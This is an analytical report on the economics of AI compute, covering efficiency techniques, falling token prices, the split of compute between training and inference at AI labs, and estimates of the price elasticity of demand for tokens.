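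Sellers' profit margins may fall further. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If part of that gap is profit, a customer who switches to an open model pays about 90% less, but the compute used falls by a smaller percentage. Sellers that accept losses to win customers also lower prices without reducing the compute used.

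Model sizes offer a rough check that doesn't depend on prices. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 64% and cost $0.08. The price fell 750-fold, or tenfold a year, while the parameters used for each token fell nearly 60-fold, or about fourfold a year. An even smaller model might have matched GPT-3's score, so the reduction in parameters could be larger. Most of the yearly price decline came from fewer calculations per token, and the remaining factor of 13 over the whole period came from cheaper chips, better serving software and lower margins.

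Using fewer tokens does not always cut the cost proportionally either. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was about three times as expensive.

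Some of the saving only moves compute from inference to training. A developer can get more ability from each token a small model writes by training it for much longer than usual or on a large model's output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a ratio in which cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At the low end, a company adds nine times the original training compute and saves 90% of the inference compute, so total compute falls only if customers would otherwise have used more than ten times as much compute as the original training run. At the high end, the threshold is 110 times. The trade suits models with hundreds of millions of users, but it could easily raise total compute use for a model that the company replaces after a few months.

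### The main techniques

**Lower precision** means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 gigabytes at four, so a chip moves a quarter as much data each time it reads the weights. Chips designed for four-bit arithmetic also do more operations per second. Lower precision accounts for part of the large gains that Nvidia and SemiAnalysis report for Blackwell chips over Hopper chips, but neither reports how much. These savings cannot continue at the same pace, because four bits can be halved only twice before reaching one, and models usually lose accuracy well before that.

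**Mixture-of-experts models** divide much of the network into parts called experts, and a small component chooses a few of them for each token. This cuts the arithmetic on Kimi K2.6's weights by about 97% compared with using every expert. That figure overstates the gain, because an ordinary "dense" model of equal ability would need far fewer than Kimi's trillion parameters.

Comparisons of finished models have the opposite problem, because they combine the effects of several improvements. DeepSeek V3 outperformed Llama 3, the next-best open model, with a tenth of the training compute, but according to Epoch AI it did so with new forms of attention and prediction as well as an improved mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues found that dense models were the most cost-efficient at low scores but stopped improving at an error rate of about 40% on GPQA Diamond, while mixture-of-experts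 models led at lower error rates. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models are often newer and may owe their lead to better data or training.

**Compressed attention** shrinks the KV cache. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, stores one short list of numbers per token and layer in place of the full keys and values. Kimi K2.6's compact cache is another example. **Sparse attention** leaves the cache at full size, but the model looks up only some of the earlier tokens. A model that looks up 12,000 of 120,000 tokens reads a tenth as much, plus whatever it needs to choose them. Epoch AI lists both techniques among the causes of falling costs but doesn't estimate their separate contributions.

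**Distillation**, which trains a small model on the answers and reasoning of a large one, helps explain why abilities reach small models so quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the cheapest current models match the previous quarter's flagships on most agentic and professional benchmarks. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from that of better data and design. Epoch AI judges that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably can't work as capable general agents, however good their training is.

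**Routing** sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. This could save a lot of money, since Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-tier models have 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds that simple routing is enough to pick the best model for each kind of task.

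The compute saved by routing depends on how much the easy requests used before. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and go to a model that needs a sixth of the compute to handle them. If they previously used 80% of all compute, the total falls by two-thirds. If they were short questions that used only 20%, it falls by 17%. The second case seems more realistic where agents are common, because a small share of long sessions uses so much of the compute. Customers also already do some of this routing themselves. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly choose models near the frontier, while users of translation and role-play choose much weaker ones.

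### Which techniques help long agent runs

Agents have a different bottleneck from short chats. In agent work, the final output can be as little as 5% to 15% of all tokens, according to Business Standard's *Tokens to usage*, and the rest is context. Even with prompt caching, the model has to read that context for every token it generates.

The table below shows the effect in the amount of data a rack moves for each token it generates. It assumes a trillion-parameter model with eight-bit weights, a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, and 500 users sharing each read of the weights. It excludes the data needed to select tokens in sparse attention.

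| Change to the model | Chat with 2,000 tokens of context | Agent with 120,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 GB | 6.2 GB |
| Four-bit weights | 1.1 GB | 5.2 GB |
| Half as many bits in the cache | 2.0 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Attention reads a tenth of the cache | 2.0 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B in its place | 0.3 GB | 15.7 GB |

Lower-precision weights almost halve the load for a chat but reduce the agent's load by only a sixth. Sparse attention reduces the agent's load by more than 60% but hardly changes the chat's. The table omits mixture-of-experts designs because they mainly save arithmetic, which is valuable when a server reads a new prompt but much less so for an agent whose context is already cached.

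Replacing the trillion-parameter model with a small one may increase the amount of data moved at long contexts. Llama 3.1 8B moves more data because its cache for the same text is more than three times as large, even though it has fewer than a hundredth as many parameters. The small model still does less arithmetic, and its designers could give it a more compact cache. On long agent runs, distillation therefore saves the most when developers combine it with attention that needs a smaller cache.

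Routing in the middle of an agent session has a similar drawback. One model can't use another's KV cache, so a new model would have to process the whole context. At the median step in TraceLab, that means processing as many tokens as about 137 ordinary steps do. Operators can avoid this by choosing the model before the session starts, or by giving a subtask to a cheaper agent that starts with its own short context.

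Training a model to reach the answer with less text saves compute in both kinds of use. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In a long session, shorter reasoning saves additional compute because the model has fewer tokens to read back at every later step.

### Can efficiency keep up with use?

If token use grows 4.6-fold a year, as Google's API traffic did, and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the compute per token has to fall by about a quarter each year for supply to keep up. A threefold algorithmic gain is far more than enough if people keep using models of the same ability.

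Roodman and Bye's figures imply that a newly reached ability would become about 350 times cheaper over its first two years if the decline slowed steadily, but many users miss this saving because they keep switching to the newest model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason at greater length. The increase continued in 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its caching charges by 75%.

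Frontier models may also keep growing. The compute used to train them has increased fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's parameters grow with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a frontier model's compute per token would rise about 2.2-fold a year.

The balance then depends on how much work stays at a fixed level of ability. Suppose that each year the compute needed per token falls to a third for that work but grows to 2.2 times as much for frontier work. Nearly four-fifths of current compute use would have to stay at a fixed level to cut average compute per token by a quarter. If frontier models stopped needing more compute per token, about two-fifths would be enough. The second assumption is plausible, since sparser designs and longer training can hold down the number of parameters a model uses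 for each token. But Demirer and colleagues report that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant as prices at fixed ability collapsed, so buyers have been using much of the savings to buy better models.

The threefold gain may also be too optimistic for real work, because developers can train their models for the tests. Zhu flagged six benchmarks on which newer models did suspiciously well. Leaving them out hardly changed the models' ranking but considerably reduced the measured price decline under two of the three statistical treatments. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a similar pattern in the Epoch AI data, where prices fell faster on benchmarks without randomised elements, which are easier to train for. In Roodman and Bye's results, prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

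The evidence for agents is even thinner. The SWE-bench estimate is consistent with no progress, and Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell. That result is weak evidence against a decline, because Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* gives more reason for optimism, because its cheap models caught up with recent flagships on agentic tests too.

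### Counting hardware gains only once

Forecasts often combine falling prices with growing capacity, which can easily count the same improvement twice. The 13-fold yearly fall in price and estimates of the world's capacity both include cheaper and faster chips. Multiplying 13 by the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would suggest that the world can do 60 times as much work of a given difficulty each year, but that figure double-counts the improvement in chips.

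Only the algorithmic part of the price fall belongs in that calculation, and even the threefold estimate overlaps with the 4.6. Li's index rates newer chips higher for calculating with fewer bits. Using fewer bits also lowers the price of tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues' hardware adjustment may not fully remove that effect, so some of the gain from four-bit arithmetic probably appears in both figures. A forecaster would similarly double-count software updates for installed chips by adding them to capacity and also counting them as algorithmic progress.

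Using the 2.6-fold yearly growth in eight-bit operations mostly avoids double counting gains from lower precision. Combined with a threefold algorithmic gain, this growth means the world's chips could do roughly eight times as much work of a fixed difficulty each year. The increase may be somewhat larger for agents, because counting operations leaves out the memory improvements that long contexts depend on.

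## Company accounts: how compute is divided between training and inference

Better chips and software help customers only if AI companies use the extra capacity to serve them. These companies also need compute to develop their next models, and development seems to use most of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic spent at most 34% of its compute budget on serving outside users in the first half of 2026. OpenAI probably spent about 40% in 2025.

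### The split at each company

The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing and amended in November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates the split from the expense categories. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, and free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, or 7%. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The first two amounts are upper limits, probably because their categories include some expenses other than compute.

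A year earlier, outside users had accounted for up to 49%. Their share fell even though revenue rose 14-fold, because serving costs rose only 2.3-fold while spending on research compute rose fivefold. Better efficiency probably held serving costs down, and so did the shortage of compute. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its split comes from press reports. Epoch AI cites reports that in 2024 the company spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, so inference was 31% of the total. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website attributes a lower figure to Epoch AI, roughly a quarter. OpenAI spread the research cost over several years, so its actual outlay may have been larger, which could explain the difference. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that 40% of OpenAI's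 compute went to inference. A guess on Patel's website puts the current share close to 50% or higher.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts list costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Those payments are consistent with press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, but they don't show how the compute was divided between training and inference.

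| Company | Period | Compute spending | Share for outside users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.8 billion | about 31% | Press reports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $16 billion | about 40% | Press reports, Epoch AI's assumption |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 49% | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 34% | Prospectus |
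| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $180 million | 21% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $192 million | 5% | Prospectus |

Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending provides the full-year estimate for Anthropic and the figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic estimate predates the prospectus, so comparing the two helps show how reliable such press reports are. The estimated total of $6.8 billion was about 7% below the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the draft prospectus.

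The inference shares for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't directly comparable, because both companies' models also run on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic pays for that compute, so its spending includes it. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only 20% of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimated in May that counting Microsoft's inference with OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's compute by about 25%, and by 50% at most. If 40% of OpenAI's own compute went to inference, the inference share for its models on all clouds would be about 52%, and at most 60%.

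Google's public figures divide compute by business unit, so they are of little use for separating training from inference. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Gemini for businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend content. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. That range is so wide that any estimate of DeepMind's training share would be a guess.

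### How fast spending is growing

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If Anthropic's spending stays level in the fourth quarter, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or nearly 60% of OpenAI's, up from less than half in 2025.

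Spending has lately grown faster than the compute it buys. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was 4.8 times that of a year earlier, but $5.0 billion of it was for compute under short-term contracts. The company wrote that short-term compute currently costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If short-term compute cost twice as much as multi-year compute, and Anthropic had bought none of it a year earlier, the bill would have grown about 3.6-fold at constant prices.

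Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that it had risen from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. By the same method, it was about $1.72 in the third quarter, when revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter but compute spending grew by more than 75%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the revenue growth. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. It paid a premium for chips at short notice, accepting a lower margin rather than turning away customers or slowing its research, which is fairly direct evidence that compute was scarce.

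Anthropic is already under contract to increase its compute spending. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, $69.8 billion of the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September. It spent about $22 billion on compute in the previous twelve months.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

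Most of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the leading laboratories, even though the laboratories' bills are large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. The OpenAI figure is the firmest because it is converted from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that the company disclosed. The Anthropic figure is based partly on a memo about the company by OpenAI, its competitor.

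Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it took two, about 12 million. The three companies therefore used 20% to 30% of the compute in operation. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute, and Epoch AI's first guess is that their AI laboratories used half of that share. The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the total.

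Google and Meta use much of the rest to recommend content and choose advertisements. The models behind an Instagram feed are large transformers, the same kind of network as a language model. They used about half of Meta's AI compute, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Google Cloud's customers use another large part. Epoch AI lists the likely remaining users as smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and models for images, audio, biology and robotics, but doesn't estimate how much each uses.

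Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it out, so ownership is more concentrated than use.

OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of compute for some years by taking a larger share of it. They have the money, since their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI. If they began with 17.5% of the world's compute, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's tripled, everyone else's would still grow 2.8-fold in the first year. In the fifth year it would grow less than 1.8-fold, and the two companies would end that year with about three-quarters of the total. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, the rate recent chip sales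 suggest, the two companies would need all of it after about four years.

Epoch AI expects the laboratories' growth to slow to the pace of chip production at that point. To keep growing fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Until then, OpenAI or Anthropic could be short of computing power without a global chip shortage. They may be waiting for contracts to start, or bidding against Meta's advertising business, which earns good money from the same hardware.

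### Does inference take two-thirds of AI compute?

TechRadar's *Enterprise IT infrastructure isn’t built for AI inference*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the network company Megaport, cites the consultancy Deloitte for the common claim that inference already accounts for two-thirds of AI compute. The article gives neither a year nor a definition for the figure, which could be a share of the world's chips, spending, electricity use or operations performed. It also cites a McKinsey projection that inference will make up 30% to 40% of data-centre demand by 2030. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because data centres also do a great deal of computing unrelated to AI.

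Every published account of spending at the leading laboratories puts inference's share below two-thirds. Even with all of Microsoft's hosting included, OpenAI's share is at most 60%.

The two-thirds claim could still be true worldwide. If the five laboratories use 45% of AI compute and put 40% of it into inference, their inference accounts for 18% of the world's AI compute. Inference would then have to take about 88% of everyone else's compute to bring the total to two-thirds. That is possible if most of the other chips rank advertisements and run finished models for businesses. But recommendation models also need training, and MiniMax and Z.ai spent far more on development than on serving customers. A worldwide inference share somewhat above half seems to fit these figures better, though nobody has measured it.

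### Where training and inference overlap

Company accounts classify compute spending by purpose, but the hardware needed depends on the type of calculation. The cost of a chip that writes text for a research project is recorded as research, even though the chip does the same prefill and decode as one that answers a customer. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes other uses in that category. Before the final run that produces a released model, companies run experiments at various scales, train models they never release and use existing models to write training data.

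Reinforcement learning adds to this overlap. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the company trains on every attempt. Generation takes a much larger share of the time, because it leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If it were a tenth as efficient as the training step, it would occupy the chips for 77% of the time. Discarding poor attempts before training would raise that share further.

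Agents now do much of the AI labs' own work too. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't continue for long, because if internal agents began at 1% of a company's compute and their use doubled monthly while the company's total compute tripled each year, they would use more than a third of the total after six months.

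The two-thirds claim might hold even for Anthropic if compute is counted by type of calculation. Outside users took up to 34% of its compute in the first half of 2026. If half of the remaining 66% went to reinforcement learning attempts, synthetic data and internal agents, text generation would make up to 67% of the total. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual share, so the half is only an illustration. Because this internal work also generates text, it can use the memory-heavy chips suited to decode even when no customer is waiting for an answer.

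### The trade-off and its effect on scarcity

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that companies should divide compute roughly equally between the two, because extra training can replace some inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range for how much extra training this takes. At the low end, a tenfold cut in inference compute takes ten times as much training compute. A company could then use 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, 10 on each, or 100 on training and 1 on inference. The totals are 101, 20 and 101 units, so the equal split uses by far the least compute. At the high end, the same cut takes 100 times as much training compute, and the split that uses the least compute gives two-thirds to inference.

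OpenAI and Anthropic spend less than half of their compute budgets on inference, and one likely reason is growth. If a company trains a model six months before customers use it and inference grows fourfold a year, training spending today should match inference spending six months from now, which will be twice today's. Inference then gets a third of current spending. If inference grows 2.3-fold a year, as Anthropic's serving costs did, it gets 40%. Both results are close to the actual shares, but the calculation ignores experiments and failed projects, so the match may be partly luck.

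Dwarkesh gives another reason. A lab that spends most of its compute on inference is in effect saying that further training isn't worth the money and that it has become a cloud provider. Investors value these companies on the opposite assumption.

Compute used for research can be shifted to customers. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool, so halving the research share would roughly double what it can offer outside users. If demand grew as fast as Google's API traffic, 4.6-fold a year, that would cover five or six months of growth, and the company could do it only once. If growth slowed, there would be less reason to train ahead of demand, so some research compute could go to customers without any sacrifice. Raising outside users' share from 34% to 50% would increase serving capacity by almost half.

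Compute already moves to whoever pays more. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre for its own models, then rented all of its capacity, equivalent to 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. The deal, which also included part of a second site, was worth up to $15 billion a year, twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. OpenAI also moved capacity to uses that pay more when it dropped its video app Sora.

But research also uses capacity that cheaper inference frees up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If the customers it couldn't serve would have paid at a similar rate, moving compute from research to inference would have immediately raised its profit. Yet it put two-thirds of its compute into research and internal use while telling investors that demand exceeded supply. Some of that research probably ran at night on chips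 that customers didn't need, so not all of it took capacity from them. Google similarly gave DeepMind's research priority for capacity that its cloud business could have sold.

A laboratory's shortage thus partly results from its own decisions, and halving the cost of inference wouldn't necessarily end it. Research demand for chips may grow further. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If agents make research more productive, each additional chip used for research is worth more, and research demand no longer depends on how many human researchers a company employs.

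Research compute is limited by what a company can afford, because it earns nothing until a better model reaches customers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products is nearing saturation. Several of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of use, so it would have reason to use spare chips for research for as long as it could pay for them. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the commitments due over the following year.

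## Economic theory and statistics: whether cheaper tokens raise total compute use

Research uses some of the compute that better software frees, and customers can take up the rest by using AI more. If they respond strongly enough to lower prices, total compute use rises even though each task needs less. Published estimates of this response for language models range from zero to slightly more than proportional. Most of these estimates measure how customers choose between sellers or models, which is a poor guide to how much AI people would use if every price fell.

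### Coal and the rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, describe two opposing effects behind his argument. An efficient engine burns less coal for the same work, but it also makes factory goods and transport cheaper, so people buy more of them and the engines do more work. If buyers respond weakly, coal use still falls, though by less than the efficiency gain alone would suggest. A strong enough response raises coal use, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

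Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that got cheaper, as when a developer runs more coding agents because each run costs less. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings elsewhere. A firm that cuts its token bill by $1,000 might spend the money on AI-generated video, which takes a lot of compute, or on office chairs, which take almost none. Energy economists also study rebound across the whole economy, according to *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026). The estimates for AI cover only direct rebound.

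### The elasticity condition

Suppose people buy tokens from models of a fixed ability at a price *p*, and their use follows this rule:

**use = A × p^(−ε)**

Here *ε* is the price elasticity, written as a positive number. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 1% price cut raises use by about 1.1%. *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users and what the models can do.

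If competition keeps the price equal to the cost of compute, then *p* = *r*/*g*, where *r* is the rental price of a unit of compute and *g* is the number of tokens that unit can produce. Dividing use by *g* gives the compute that customers need:

**compute demanded = A × (r/g)^(−ε) / g = A × r^(−ε) × g^(ε − 1)**

In this formula, greater efficiency lowers the price, which raises token use by a factor of *g^ε*, and it lowers the compute per token by a factor of *g*. More efficient software therefore raises the demand for compute only if the elasticity *ε* is above 1, and at exactly 1 the two effects cancel out.

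The table shows what a tenfold efficiency gain does if the rental price of compute stays the same. The last column gives the rebound as a share of the compute that the gain would have saved if use had not changed.

| Elasticity | Token use | Compute demanded | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 times | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 100% |
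| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times | 129% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times | 1,100% |

With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise total compute use by 26%. That is technically a Jevons paradox, but it would hardly matter in a market where capacity multiplies every year. An elasticity of 2 would matter a great deal, because the same gain would raise compute use tenfold.

The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. A seller that keeps the saving as profit gets the full reduction in compute, because its unchanged price gives customers no new reason to use more. Sellers of closed models, whose weights are not public, often do this. Demirer and colleagues found that these models mostly keep their launch price. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Customers of closed models therefore get most of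 their price cuts by switching to a new model.

The formula also assumes that tokens are the only cost of using AI. Suppose a coding task costs $1 in tokens and $10 in the time a developer spends describing the task and checking the result. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the full cost falls from $11 to $10.10, or about 8%. Even if demand has an elasticity of 2 with respect to the full cost, the number of tasks rises by only 19%, and compute demand falls to 12% of its old level.

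*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing elasticities between 0.2 and 0.7 in its energy forecasts. It argues that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services, so their price does little to limit demand. The argument gets weaker as agents become more independent. Tokens may be most of the cost of using an agent that works overnight and needs a minute of checking in the morning, so a fall in their price could raise demand a great deal.

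### Adding the supply of chips

Compute demanded cannot exceed the available capacity, *K*. If the rental price adjusts until the two are equal, it settles at:

**r = (A × g^(ε − 1) / K)^(1/ε)**

Rental prices therefore rise when *A* × *g*^(ε − 1) grows faster than *K*. With a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and 2.6-fold growth in chip capacity, the formula gives the growth in *A* above which compute becomes more expensive:

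| Elasticity | Yearly growth in *A* above which rental prices rise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold |
| 1 | 2.6-fold |
| 1.1 | 2.3-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 0.87-fold (a 13% fall) |

If the elasticity were 2, compute would become more expensive even without new users or new model capabilities. If it were 0.5, underlying demand would have to grow 4.5-fold every year to keep rental prices level.

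Low elasticity makes shortages more expensive for buyers, though. If *A* × *g*^(ε − 1) outgrows capacity by 20%, rental prices rise by 44% at an elasticity of 0.5 but by only 10% at an elasticity of 2. Customers who barely respond to price need less compute after an efficiency gain, but in a shortage it takes a much larger price increase to make them cut back.

### Growth that is not rebound

*A* grows when a model can do something that no model could do before at any price, when new customers sign up, or when an employer starts to allow AI at work. This growth would happen even if prices never changed, so it is not rebound. Jevons's coal figures have the same problem, because a growing industrial country would have burned more coal even with the old engines.

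Fortune (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy Bain who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But the same figures fit many other combinations:

| Elasticity | Growth due to the lower price | Growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
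| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1.1 | 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

Every row has the same compute use in 2025, but the rows imply different growth after that. If prices stopped falling and everything else kept growing at the same rate, token use would grow 3.9-fold in the following year in the top row and 1.4-fold in the bottom row. Calling the whole increase a Jevons paradox assumes that falling prices caused all of it.

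The result also depends on which price one uses. Borri and colleagues found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026, while tokens grew almost 1,400-fold. Those numbers imply an elasticity above 10, which is implausibly high. If the price of a fixed level of ability fell 13-fold a year, it fell roughly 350-fold over the period, and using that price gives an elasticity of about 1.2. Neither number is a real estimate of elasticity, because OpenRouter also gained many customers over the same period.

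### Estimates from OpenRouter

Measuring elasticity properly requires prices that change for reasons unrelated to demand. Demirer and colleagues looked for such prices among open models, which any company with enough chips can offer. Several providers often sell the same model at different prices, so comparing providers holds model quality constant. The researchers collected daily token counts from OpenRouter's public website, for a total of 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one provider on one day. Prices for each provider were available only from April 2025, so the data cover about eight months.

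They estimated how token use varied with price, adjusting for the provider's speed, delay before the first token and maximum context length. When they otherwise adjusted only for the date, the elasticity was 0.55. That figure is too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing observations of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The strictest version, which compared providers of the same model on the same day and adjusted for each provider's usual level of business, gave 1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

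Demirer and colleagues see "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run, although an elasticity of 1.11 would narrowly support the paradox if it applied to the whole market. Customers can respond to a price difference between two providers by switching, but they can respond to a general price cut only by using more AI. The elasticity for the whole market should therefore be well below 1.11.

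Borri and colleagues repeated the exercise using OpenRouter's internal records over a longer period, ending in April 2026. Their first two estimates, 0.45 and 1.17, are close to the originals. In the strictest version, however, the sign flipped, meaning that providers with higher prices had slightly more traffic. This coefficient, 0.28, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its 95% range rules out any elasticity above about 0.4.

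That is a serious problem for the 1.11 estimate, since this version was supposed to be the most credible. But it doesn't show that customers ignore prices. After the adjustments, the only price differences left come from providers changing their prices relative to competitors. If a provider raises its price because it is busy, high prices would appear to attract customers. The price changes may also be too few or too unusual to support a reliable estimate.

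Aubakirova and colleagues compared models rather than providers. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They used the average price customers paid after discounts for cached input, but did not adjust for model quality.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but processed about 50% more tokens. Qwen 2 7B, a small model that cost 5 cents per million, had about one nine-thousandth of Claude's traffic. Customers were choosing the model that could do the job, so we can't infer from this comparison how use of Claude would change if its price fell.

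The same study reports some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Developers built them into many products, used longer contexts and ran more iterations, and total use rose sharply. The study gives no before-and-after measurement that would separate the effect of the low price from that of the models' other attractions, and it states that it does not attempt a formal analysis of the Jevons paradox or of causes.

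### Older estimates from cloud computing

Companies have rented ordinary computing power for much longer than they have bought tokens. Hull and Sattath collected three studies of that market. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud servers in 2013. More recently, Jin, Peng and Wang found average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for groups of virtual machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. Brand and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market that offers both regular servers and cheaper spare capacity.

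| Study | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Providers of the same open model, 2025 | 1.11 |
| Borri and colleagues | The same, with data to April 2026 | No detectable response |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, to November 2025 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Jiang, Lee and Zomaya | Amazon cloud servers, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Jin, Peng and Wang | Groups of virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 |
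| Brand and colleagues | Regular and spare cloud capacity | About 0.5 |

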